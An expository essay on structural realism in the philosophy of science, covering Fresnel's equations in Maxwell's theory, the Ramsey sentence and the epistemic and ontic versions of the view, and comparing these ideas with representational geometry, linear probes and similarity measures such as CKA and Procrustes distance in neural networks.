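# Structural realism and the convergence of representational geometry, in science and in ethics

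## Background: scientific realism, learned representations and moral realism

In the philosophy of science, structural realism is the view that we should believe a successful theory's claims about structure, roughly the relations among things in the world, but withhold belief from its claims about the nature of those things. A similar contrast appears in machine learning, where separately trained neural networks often arrange the same inputs in similar patterns of nearness and distance, although the numbers inside the networks differ. Networks also learn some moral concepts, so the comparison extends to ethics, where philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts.

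### Scientific realism and the argument from success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes scientific realism as a positive attitude towards the content of our best theories, including the parts about things that nobody can perceive with unaided senses, such as protons. A realist holds that the world science investigates exists independently of minds, that statements about protons are literally true or false, and that the best theories give us knowledge of such things. Realists usually claim only that these theories are approximately true, and approximate truth has proved hard to define. Bas van Fraassen, a well-known opponent of realism, holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is correct about everything observable, and that one can stay agnostic about the rest.

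The chief argument for realism is the no-miracles argument. It takes its name from Hilary Putnam's remark in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, set out the reasoning with examples. Scientists calculate with electrons, curved space-time and DNA, and the calculations correctly predict what people observe. Someone who denies that any of these things exist has to leave the correct predictions unexplained. The realist can explain them: the things exist, and the theories are partly true accounts of how they behave. In premises, the argument runs:

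1. Our best theories are very successful. They yield accurate predictions and allow people to intervene in nature with precision.
2. If those theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. If they are approximately true, the success is what one would expect.
4. So our best theories are probably at least approximately true.

Realists often give most weight to novel predictions, those that the theory was not built to fit. A standard example is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc. A test confirmed this surprising prediction. Bastianelli notes in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument* that Putnam still endorsed the argument in a 2012 paper, after decades of revising his views on realism.

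Van Fraassen denied that the success of science calls for this kind of explanation. He argued that unsuccessful theories die out, as unsuccessful organisms do, so it is no surprise that the surviving theories are successful. This accounts for the success of current theories as a group but leaves open why a particular theory works, and the answer may lie in its claims about unobservable things.

Other critics have found a mistake about probability in the argument. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease but wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, only about one positive result in a hundred is correct. Similarly, a theory's success is weak evidence of its truth unless we know how common approximately true theories are among the candidates, and nobody knows that. Some realists answer that the argument was never meant as a calculation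 of probabilities.

### The pessimistic induction

Fresnel's theory also illustrates the main problem for realists. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an ether, an elastic solid filling all of space, and physicists no longer believe that such a solid exists. Putnam argued that if the theoretical entities of each generation turned out not to exist by the standards of later science, it would be hard to avoid concluding that today's theoretical terms also refer to nothing. His solution was to interpret earlier scientists charitably. Nothing exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of the electron, but there are particles with the right charge and mass that produce the effects Bohr was explaining, so we should take him to have been talking about them. Putnam did not extend this charity to the ether or to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies released.

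Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, built the historical worry into a case against realism. Larry Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, which meant that it had served in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of phenomena. He then listed a dozen theories that he took to have met this standard and whose central terms, as we now believe, referred to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, the caloric theory of heat and the ethers of nineteenth-century physics. About Fresnel's bright spot he remarked, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does". For every successful theory that we still regard as referring to real things, he thought, one could find half a dozen that we do not. Philosophers usually state the resulting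 argument, the pessimistic induction, like this:

1. Many past theories were successful, and we now hold that they were false and that their central terms referred to nothing.
2. Present theories are not different in kind from those past theories.
3. So present theories are probably false as well, however successful they are.

The ratio of six to one is little more than a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that there is no settled way to count theories or judge which succeeded, and that the evidence for current medicine is far better than the evidence for the humours ever was. The base-rate problem also arises again, because an induction from past failures depends on how common false theories are in the relevant population.

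Even without the counting, however, a few of Laudan's clearest examples are enough to show that a theory can make striking predictions while being wrong about what exists, so truth is not the only possible explanation of success. Laudan also found unsuccessful theories that were about real things. The theory that continents move was about real things by Putnam's charitable standard, but it was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years before geologists adopted a modified version.

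The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes an impasse for anyone who finds both arguments persuasive. The success of science seems to require that its theories be at least partly true, but the history of science seems to show that successful theories are mostly wrong about what the world contains. One response is to believe only part of a theory. That part would have to explain why the theory succeeded and survive when scientists replace the theory. If Fresnel's theory had such a part, the truth of that part could explain the bright spot, and the loss of the ether would not matter.

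Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos both tried to separate the working parts of old theories from the idle ones in this way. Kyle Stanford objected that realists use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two lists are bound to agree. Psillos replied that one can use the old theory alone to work out which parts produced a prediction, and only then check whether scientists kept them. In 1989 John Worrall proposed that the part to believe is the structure, and his proposal started the current debate about structural realism.

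### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The output depends on the input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights usually start at random values, and training then adjusts them gradually until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. The steps are grouped in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. The part of the network that turns a representation into an output or a choice is called the readout.

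A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If a layer produces D numbers for each input, its representations of N inputs form a table with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) defines a similarity measure as a rule that takes two such tables, made from the same inputs, and returns a single score. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so the measure can compare a small network with a large one.

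The individual entries are not comparable in this way. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes two image classifiers with about the same accuracy. One represents a Persian cat as a list of 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as a list of 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Different designs account for some of the mismatch, but a different random start changes the numbers even when the design and the data are the same. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes that networks that differ only in their random start still make highly correlated predictions on data like their training data.

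Two networks can represent the same inputs with different numbers but the same distances between them. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (0, −1), while a second represents the cat as (0, 1), the dog as (−0.6, 0.8) and the truck as (1, 0). Each input has a different vector in the second network, but the second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances are the same in both: about 0.63 from cat to dog, 1.41 from cat to truck and 1.79 from dog to truck. A network's representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among its representations.

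Real networks match less exactly. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network several times on images of handwritten digits. They found that the distances between representations were approximately the same each time, while the coordinates differed. Researchers use "convergence" to mean this sort of agreement, sometimes between networks of quite different kinds.

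Concepts can also correspond to directions in the space. For example, subtracting the word vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". If that holds, the same arrow leads from any male word to its female counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is represented as a direction, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always blame a failure on the choice of feature.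 Results also depend heavily on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

To find a direction, researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a network's representations as its input. They collect inputs with and without some property, record the representation of each, and fit a rule that tells the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold:

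*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The probe's weights are defined in one network's coordinates. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, if an invertible matrix *A* turns each representation *h* into *Ah*, the probe gives the same totals only if its weights change from *w* to (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. A probe copied unchanged from one network to another will therefore usually fail, even where a new probe trained on the second network would find the same property.

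Lee and colleagues' study of a network trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates how much depends on the property one looks for. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the network had held the information in a different form from the one they first tested.

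A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the representation, but not that the network relies on it. Lee and colleagues treat these as logically separate claims. To establish the second, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example that "Nigel ought to keep his promise" purports to report a fact, just as "Nyx is a black cat" does. Many philosophers count a view as moral realism only if it also holds that moral facts are objective. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth a thousand dollars only because of what people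 think. Someone who believes that moral facts exist but depend on what people think, as the diamond's price does, is a realist in a minimal sense but an anti-realist in the more traditional sense.

Naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts are part of the world that science describes. One example is a utilitarian who holds that being obligatory is the same property as producing the most happiness. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are objective but different in kind from the facts science describes. G. E. Moore defended this view in 1903 by arguing that we can sensibly ask whether a thing is good, whatever natural properties we know it has. Naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

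Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but think that none of them is true because the world contains no moral properties. An atheist takes a similar view of claims about what God wants. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts. In A. J. Ayer's early version, calling stealing money wrong amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Expressivism is the best-known form of non-cognitivism, the wider view that moral judgments are not the kind of thing that can be true or false.

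Scientific realists can point to successful predictions, but philosophers dispute whether anything in ethics plays the same role. Gilbert Harman and J. L. Mackie argued that upbringing and culture explain our moral beliefs equally well whether or not there are moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain events, and that Hitler's depravity, for example, helps explain what he did.

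These debates leave open whether separately trained networks that learn the same concepts converge only on the relational geometry of those concepts or come to share something more. They also leave open whether a moral realist who kept only the structure, and gave up any claim about what goodness or wrongness is in itself, would have enough left to count as a position in ethics.

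## Worrall's structural realism and what counts as structure

In his 1989 paper *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?*, John Worrall sought a position that respected both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. Some realists had extended Putnam's charity even to the ether, taking Fresnel's word to refer to whatever really produces optical effects. Worrall thought this missed the point. Two theories can share a term and still describe very different worlds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He looked instead for what the later theory had kept. In the case of light, he wrote, "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content".

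### Fresnel's equations in Maxwell's theory

In the 1820s Fresnel described light as a wave in which the particles of the ether moved at right angles to the light's direction of travel. When the wave reached glass, part of it was reflected and part entered the glass, and Fresnel worked out how large each part would be. About forty years later James Clerk Maxwell described light as oscillating electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell still supposed that a medium carried these fields, but his equations did not depend on one, and later physicists dropped the idea.

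Fresnel's equations for reflection follow from Maxwell's theory unchanged. One of them covers light that vibrates parallel to the surface of the glass:

reflected amplitude ÷ incoming amplitude = −sin(*a* − *b*) ÷ sin(*a* + *b*)

The amplitude is the size of the vibration. The light arrives at angle *a* and continues inside the glass at angle *b*, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. A second equation covers light that vibrates in the other direction, and two more give the amplitude of the light that enters the glass.

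As the path of light travelling through air gets closer to head-on with the glass, both angles shrink to zero and the ratio approaches (1 − *n*)/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the refractive index of the glass, a measure of how strongly it bends light. A typical value is 1.5, which gives −0.5/2.5, or −0.2. The minus sign means that the reflected vibration points the opposite way. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects (−0.2)², or 4 per cent, of the light.

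Either theory yields this number. Let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected amplitude *r* and the transmitted amplitude *t*. Fresnel assumed that the ether does not tear at the surface, so the motion on one side matches the motion on the other:

1 + *r* = *t*

He also assumed that no energy disappears. He took the ether in glass to be denser than the ether in air, and it follows that a vibration of a given size carries *n* times as much energy per second in the glass:

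1 = *r*² + *nt*²

Moving *r*² to the left and dividing by the first equation leaves 1 − *r* = *nt*.

In Maxwell's theory the amplitudes measure the electric field. The electric field along the surface has to match on the two sides, which gives 1 + *r* = *t* again. The magnetic field has to match as well. Relative to the electric field, it is *n* times as strong in the glass and changes sign in the reflected wave, so 1 − *r* = *nt*. These are the same two equations, and for *n* = 1.5 their only solution is *r* = −0.2 and *t* = 0.8. The symbols stand for movements of the ether in one derivation and for field strengths in the other.

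Worrall concluded that Fresnel was completely wrong about the nature of light, but that his theory worked because he was right about its structure. The prediction of the bright spot behind the disc comes from a different part of Fresnel's work, his treatment of diffraction, but physicists still use that mathematics too.

Henri Poincaré had drawn the same lesson from the same case almost ninety years earlier. In *Theories of Modern Physics*, he answered people who thought science must be bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. Fresnel, he said, had aimed to predict optical phenomena, and his equations still did so. Poincaré denied that this reduced theories to practical recipes, because "these equations express relations", and the relations are real even if we have to rename the things that stand in them. Fresnel called them motion, and Maxwell called them electric current. Poincaré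 thought the things themselves would always stay hidden. His other example was Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, some of whose equations survived when physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid.

That chapter comes from *Science and Hypothesis*, where Poincaré also explained why so much of Fresnel's optics survived. Physicists take only two things from pictures of moving particles, the conservation of energy and equations in which small changes add up, and Maxwell's theory has both.

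Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism but were afraid*, lay out the historical argument for structural realism in steps, roughly as follows:

1. When scientists replace a successful theory, they keep only its mathematical formulation and its links to what people can observe.
2. The mathematical formulation expresses the structure of the part of the world that the theory describes.
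3. What scientists keep is probably at least approximately true.
4. What they discard is probably at least approximately false.
5. So successful theories are probably right about structure and wrong about the rest.

### Three definitions of structure

The second premise means little without a definition of structure, and Poincaré and Worrall pointed to equations without giving one. An equation does describe a structure in a fairly clear sense. According to Hooke's law, *F* = −*ks*, the pull of a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. Mathematically, the equation defines a set of pairs of numbers, which need not stand for lengths and forces. For the same reason, physicists could keep Fresnel's equations when they replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field.

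However, some of what scientists keep is not an equation. Chemists who believed in phlogiston classed combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to powder) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as the reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory dropped phlogiston but kept this classification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as continuity of structure, so a definition of structure has to cover relations that scientists state in words.

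The Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, does this. Grover Maxwell, who coined the term "structural realism" in 1968, used it to explain how we can know about things we cannot observe, and Worrall and Elie Zahar later adopted it. One writes the whole theory as a single sentence and sorts its terms into those for observable things and those for unobservable things. One then replaces every term of the latter sort with a variable and adds, at the front, that there is something for each variable to stand for. Grover Maxwell's own example was a very small theory: if a radium atom decays, there is a click in a suitably placed Geiger counter. In logical notation, with *R* for being a radium atom, *D* for decaying and *C* for being such a click, it reads:

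∀*x* [(*Rx* & *Dx*) → ∃*y* *Cy*]

The Ramsey sentence of this theory is:

∃*X* ∃*Y* ∀*x* [(*Xx* & *Yx*) → ∃*y* *Cy*]

In English, there are two properties such that, if anything has both, the counter clicks. The terms "radium" and "decay" no longer appear, but "click" remains because people can hear clicks.

Frigg and Votsis note that a theory implies its Ramsey sentence but not vice versa, and that the two have exactly the same observable consequences. They add that the Ramsey sentence still commits us to unobservable properties, although it does not identify them. In an example as small as this one, the commitment is very weak, since the sentence is true if *X* is any property that nothing has. A real theory connects its terms in many places and so is harder to satisfy, but according to Newman's objection, a purely structural claim is still true of any collection with enough members.

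A Ramsey sentence can be true of several different arrangements of things, even arrangements with different numbers of things. The most exact definition of structure removes this ambiguity. It treats a structure as a set of objects together with the relations among them, and counts two structures as the same if they are isomorphic. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. Suppose we have three people of different heights and three books of different prices, and we pair the tallest person with the most expensive book, the second tallest with the second most expensive, and the shortest with the cheapest. One person is then taller than another exactly when the first person's book is more expensive than the second's, so the people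 and the books have the same structure. The two sets of vectors for a cat, a dog and a truck in the previous section also have the same structure, if the relations are the distances between them.

Structure in this sense leaves out what the objects are and what the relations mean. The structure of "taller than" is only a list of which object bears the relation to which, and whatever follows from that list. For example, it follows that the relation is transitive, meaning that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C.

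### Epistemic and ontic versions

James Ladyman pointed out in 1998 that Worrall's paper was ambiguous. Worrall may have meant that light has a nature we cannot know, or that there is nothing more to light than structure. Epistemic structural realism is the view that structure is all we can know. Ontic structural realism is the view that structure is all there is, or is what is fundamental.

Worrall has since made clear that he holds the epistemic version. He reached it by starting with ordinary scientific realism and removing what history seemed to refute. Bertrand Russell reached it from perception. He argued in 1927 that we are directly aware only of our own perceptions, which have causes in the outside world. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes, and that relations among perceptions share their logical properties with relations among the causes. If so, we can work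 out the structure of the world from the structure of experience, but nothing more, and this holds for tables and rabbits as well as for electrons. Poincaré made a related argument, that people can tell each other that one shade of green is darker than another, but not what either shade looks like. He concluded that only relations among sensations could be objective, since only they could be common to many minds.

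Ladyman thought the epistemic version did not solve the problem it was meant to solve. A Ramsey sentence refers to the same things as the original theory, but describes them instead of naming them. If the worry is that theories keep changing their account of what exists, this more cautious description does not remove it. He therefore proposed "taking structure to be primitive and ontologically subsistent", which means treating structure as something that exists in its own right.

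Quantum physics gave him another reason. In the singlet state, two electrons have opposite spins along any direction we measure, but neither has a definite spin of its own. They can also share all their other properties, including their location in an atom. No property of either electron alone distinguishes it from the other. Simon Saunders argued that the relation between them is enough to make them two, because an electron cannot have a spin opposite to its own. On this view, there being two electrons depends on a relation between them, whereas philosophers usually assume that relations depend on the things they relate.

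The usual objection is that relations need things to relate. Anjan Chakravartty, who has defended his own form of structural realism, wrote that one cannot sensibly believe in relations without believing that some things are related. Some ontic structural realists answer that the related things always turn out to be structures themselves. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam are more moderate. They accept that there are objects, but hold that all of an object's properties are relations to other objects.

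Structural realists disagree enough that their shared name can mislead. Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, recalls a workshop at which Ladyman asked the participants, who included most of the leading structural realists, to agree on a statement of what they had in common, and they could not easily do so. Votsis also reports that Ladyman never meant to deny that objects exist, although some of his early statements had suggested it. Nearly all structural realists do share the historical argument, so its premises matter to both versions.

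### How much structure survives

Fresnel's equations carried over into Maxwell's theory unchanged, which is unusual. More often the old equations are only approximately right by the standards of the new theory. In Newton's mechanics a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *mv*. In relativity it is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the two formulas differ by about half a per cent, and the difference vanishes as the speed approaches zero. Worrall accepted that this is the normal pattern and thought approximate continuity was enough for structural realism. He appealed to the correspondence principle, which requires a new theory to reduce to the old one under the conditions in which the old one succeeded.

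Michael Redhead, who was sympathetic to structural realism, raised the difficulty that a structure can change gradually as some quantity shrinks and then change in kind when the quantity reaches zero. In quantum mechanics, multiplying position by momentum gives a different result from multiplying momentum by position, and the size of the difference depends on Planck's constant. The order matters however small the constant is, and stops mattering only when the constant is exactly zero, as in classical physics. It is therefore not obvious that the classical structure approximates the quantum one.

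Votsis replies that a change of this kind can preserve some essential features while destroying others. A circle bent into an irregular loop still encloses an area and has no ends, but it loses both features if it is turned into a straight line. He counts structure as retained so long as some essential features remain, and he argues that two structures picked at random would be very unlikely to share any. But this depends on which features one calls essential. If having a centre is essential, even the first change is a break, because the irregular loop has no centre. Scientists also look for new theories that reproduce the successful predictions of the old ones, rather than picking them at random, and this alone would lead to a good deal of shared structure. Stemeroff (2022) notes that the retained structure has to be a respect in which both theories represent the same reality. Otherwise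 a critic could dismiss it, in Stathis Psillos's phrase, as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice".

Delhôtel makes a similar point about the step from classical mechanics to special relativity. One can derive both theories from the same basic requirements. He argues that if one looks at this common derivation instead of the historical sequence, the claim that structure was retained is no longer convincing.

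Scientists have also abandoned some structures. The biologist August Weismann proposed that different cells receive different portions of the hereditary material, which then direct the development of different parts of the body. Kyle Stanford offered this as a structural claim that biologists abandoned. Votsis answers that it never produced a successful prediction, and that structural realists need to defend only "operative" structures, those responsible for a theory's success. He treats René Descartes's explanation of the planets' orbits in the same way. Descartes held that a fluid vortex carries the planets around the sun, which would explain why they all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's theory did not explain this, so some philosophers think an explanation was lost. But nobody ever detected the vortex, and Halley's comet orbits in the opposite direction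 to the planets.

A harder case is Poiseuille's law, which gives the rate at which a fluid flows smoothly through a tube. The rate is proportional to the fourth power of the radius, and doctors use the law to calculate blood flow. Hans Radder argued that one cannot recover it from quantum mechanics. Votsis points out that scientists never gave the law up, and he revises the claim of continuity to allow for structures that survive on their own, outside any newer theory. In his final version, *approximately* all operative structures survive, whether intact, in a modified form or independently. He expects further study of history to loosen the claim again.

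Each of these revisions is reasonable, but together they make the claim much harder to refute. The restriction to operative structures is also open to Stanford's complaint about realists who judge old theories by present science. The complaint doesn't matter in Weismann's case, where we can tell without any later theory that the predictions failed, but it would matter if someone called a structure inoperative only because it later disappeared.

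Survival is an imperfect sign of truth. The idea that heat is the motion of particles goes back to antiquity, but it vanished for centuries and won general acceptance only in the nineteenth century, so a true idea can fail to survive. The false idea that a moving body needs an outside force to keep it going lasted a very long time. Votsis concludes that survival is a good guide to truth only because scientists tend to keep what does well in tests. If so, history is mainly evidence about which parts of theories do well, and inferring that those parts are true still depends on the no-miracles argument.

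### Separating structure from nature

Psillos argued that structure is not enough, because an uninterpreted equation predicts nothing. To get 4 per cent from (1 − *n*)/(1 + *n*), one has to know that *n* is the refractive index and that the square of the ratio is the share of light reflected. Frigg and Votsis explain that structural realists can grant this, because they accept everything a theory implies about observable things and withhold belief only about the nature of what is unobservable.

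But if the equations connect only what people can observe, structural realism hardly differs from antirealism. Van Fraassen accepts such equations too, and his empiricist structuralism covers only the structure of observable phenomena. An equation that merely summarised measurements would also do little to explain them. So the structural realist needs the equations to describe relations among unobservable things as well.

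The minus sign in −0.2 is a good candidate. Nobody can see a light wave reverse when it reflects, but the reversal explains why a soap film much thinner than a wavelength of light looks black. Light reflected from the front of the film reverses, light reflected from the back does not, and the two cancel. This explanation works whether the wave is a moving ether or an electric field. It does assume that light consists of something that can add and cancel, but structural realists would call that a relation among amplitudes. In this case, at least, a claim about unobservable structure explains an observation without an account of what is vibrating.

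Psillos also denied that physicists kept only the equations. In deriving them, Fresnel relied on a minimal assumption about mechanics, on the conservation of energy and on the geometry of the light rays at the surface. Psillos held that these principles are not structural and that Maxwell's theory retained them. Votsis doubts that anything about them is non-structural. The reply has some force, since the conservation of energy does look like a relation among quantities. But structural realists risk calling anything structural once they learn that it survived, which would make the claim that only structure survives true by definition.

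Structural realists therefore need a way to tell structure from nature without looking at what survived theory change, and Psillos doubts that one exists. When physicists explain what an electron is, they list its properties and give the laws that govern its behaviour. This describes how the electron is structured, and Psillos sees no further nature for us to be ignorant of. In his view, there is no sharp line between structure and nature, and we can know one as well as the other.

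Frigg and Votsis answer with a distinction from logic. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is what it means. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are the standard example of terms with the same extension and different intensions. If structure concerns extensions and nature concerns intensions, the two are clearly distinct. Knowing a term's extension also tells us something about its meaning, because it rules out any meaning that would give a different extension. A term that applies to exactly the creatures with a heart cannot mean "creature with a pharynx", since some flatworms have a pharynx but neither a heart nor a kidney. But this answer defines structure in just the way that invites Newman's objection.

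Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, avoids that problem by giving up the idea that we can know only structure. He adopts Redhead's distinction between abstract and concrete structure. An abstract structure is a bare pattern, which people and books can share. A concrete structure consists of particular relations among particular kinds of properties, so the people and the books do not share one. Chakravartty thinks that science gives us knowledge of concrete structures, and that the properties in them are causal ones, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. Mass, for example, disposes a body to accelerate by a certain amount when pushed. Knowing how bodies respond to pushes therefore means knowing something about mass, which is part of their nature. Chakravartty agrees with Psillos that we cannot know structure without knowing anything about natures,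 but he still thinks the two are distinct, because a thing keeps its properties when it is not interacting with anything, whereas the relations exist only while it is.

David Papineau had objected that restricting belief to structure doesn't restrict it at all. Chakravartty's version of structural realism seems especially open to this objection, since it allows belief about natures again. Chakravartty replies that careful realists had already become structuralists without noticing, and he quotes Psillos's own account of electrons and similar entities as evidence. He still limits belief, but to what he calls detection properties, the properties through which things affect our instruments. He thinks we should suspend judgment about "auxiliary" properties, which play no part in detection. For Fresnel's equations, this means believing in the directions and intensities of the incoming, reflected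 and refracted light. The equations don't require the further claim that these are directions in an ether.

Chakravartty's distinction between detection and auxiliary properties gives a usable rule for deciding what to believe about light, but Frigg and Votsis question whether the resulting view is still structural realism. Chakravartty holds that we know the detection properties fully and the auxiliary ones not at all, so there is nothing of which we know only the structure. Frigg and Votsis add that the intensities of light beams may count as observable, in which case Worrall could believe in them too.

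## What similarity measures keep and what they ignore

Researchers who measure how similar two networks are must first choose a definition of structure, which philosophers can leave open while they argue about it. The choice of similarity measure matters because its formula determines which differences between two tables of representations can affect the score. A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to a table never affects the score. Most popular measures are invariant to rotation, so they give a perfect score to two networks whose representations differ only by a rotation. Anyone who relies on these measures has already decided that the coordinates are not part of the structure.

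### Two tables and a rotation

Suppose researchers show the same *n* inputs to two networks and record the first network's representations in a matrix *X* and the second's in a matrix *Y*. Each row gives the position of one input, and each column lists the responses of one unit, or artificial neuron, to all the inputs.

With two units and three inputs, one can work everything out by hand. Let the first network represent the inputs as

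A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 3)

The distance is 1 from A to B, 3 from A to C and √10, or about 3.16, from B to C. The nearest neighbour of A is B, and the nearest neighbour of both B and C is A. Now let the second network be one of three altered copies of the first, with A at (0, 0) in each:

- A quarter turn anticlockwise moves B to (0, 1) and C to (−3, 0). No distance changes.
- Doubling the first axis moves B to (2, 0). B is now 2 from A and about 3.61 from C, but every input keeps its nearest neighbour.
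- Multiplying the first axis by four moves B to (4, 0). B is now 4 from A while C is still 3 from A, so C replaces B as A's nearest neighbour.

A little algebra shows why no rotation can change a distance. The dot product of two representations is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, the matrix *XX*ᵀ is a table of the dot products for every pair of inputs. To rotate or reflect the representations, one multiplies *X* by an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which means a matrix for which *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The new table is therefore the same as the old one:

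(*XQ*)(*XQ*)ᵀ = *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ

In the example, the dot product of B with itself is 1, C with itself is 9, and all the others are 0, both before and after the quarter turn. Distances can be calculated from dot products. The squared distance from B to C is 1 + 9 − 2 × 0, or 10.

Conversely, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* that if two networks have the same table of dot products, their representations are rotations or reflections of a single shared set. The table therefore leaves out only the choice of axes, and no later calculation can recover the axes from the table.

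### From matching units to matching neighbours

Before computing most scores, researchers centre each table by subtracting each column's average from that column, so that moving all the points together makes no difference. The scores below are for centred tables, except those for distances and neighbours, which centring cannot affect.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, start with the strictest requirement, that each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the measure uses whichever reordering *P* of the columns brings the two tables closest together:

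one-to-one matching distance = smallest value of ‖*X* − *YP*‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After the quarter turn, the second unit responds to the three inputs as the first unit used to. But the original second unit responded to C with 3, and the only unit that now singles out C responds with −3. Reordering the units cannot correct the sign, and the distance is 3.65.

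Procrustes distance has the same formula but allows any rotation or reflection *Q* in place of *P*. It is zero for the quarter turn and 0.73 for the copy with the doubled axis, since no rotation or reflection can undo a stretch. Every reordering of the units is also a rotation or reflection, so the Procrustes distance is never larger than the one-to-one matching distance.

Williams and colleagues treat both as members of one family. Each measure in the family ignores a chosen set of transformations. It applies the transformation in that set that gives the best fit and takes the remaining misfit as the distance. The result is a true distance if none of the transformations stretches the space and they form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them always gives another transformation in the set. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third are also fairly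 close to each other. This matters for claims that many networks approach one shared representation. The standard versions of the next two measures, and of canonical correlation, do not guarantee it.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks by linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

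The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two dot-product tables. The denominator removes the effect of overall size and keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA equals 1 when the two tables are proportional, so that all the distances agree up to a common factor. Doubling both axes of the triangle would therefore leave CKA at 1, but it would change the Procrustes distance unless one first rescaled the tables.

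Doubling only the first axis gives a CKA of 0.97, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though the distance from A to B has doubled. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most, and here they vary most along the second axis because C is so far out. A measure can therefore be almost insensitive to a change without being strictly invariant to it.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. For each network, one lists how dissimilar the members of every pair of inputs are, and then one correlates the two lists, usually after replacing each number with its rank:

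RSA = correlation between rank(*d*ˣ) and rank(*d*ʸ)

Here *d*ˣ and *d*ʸ are the two lists. If dissimilarity means ordinary distance, the doubled copy scores 1, because A–B is still the shortest distance and B–C the longest. In the copy multiplied by four, A–C is shorter than A–B, and the score falls to 0.5.

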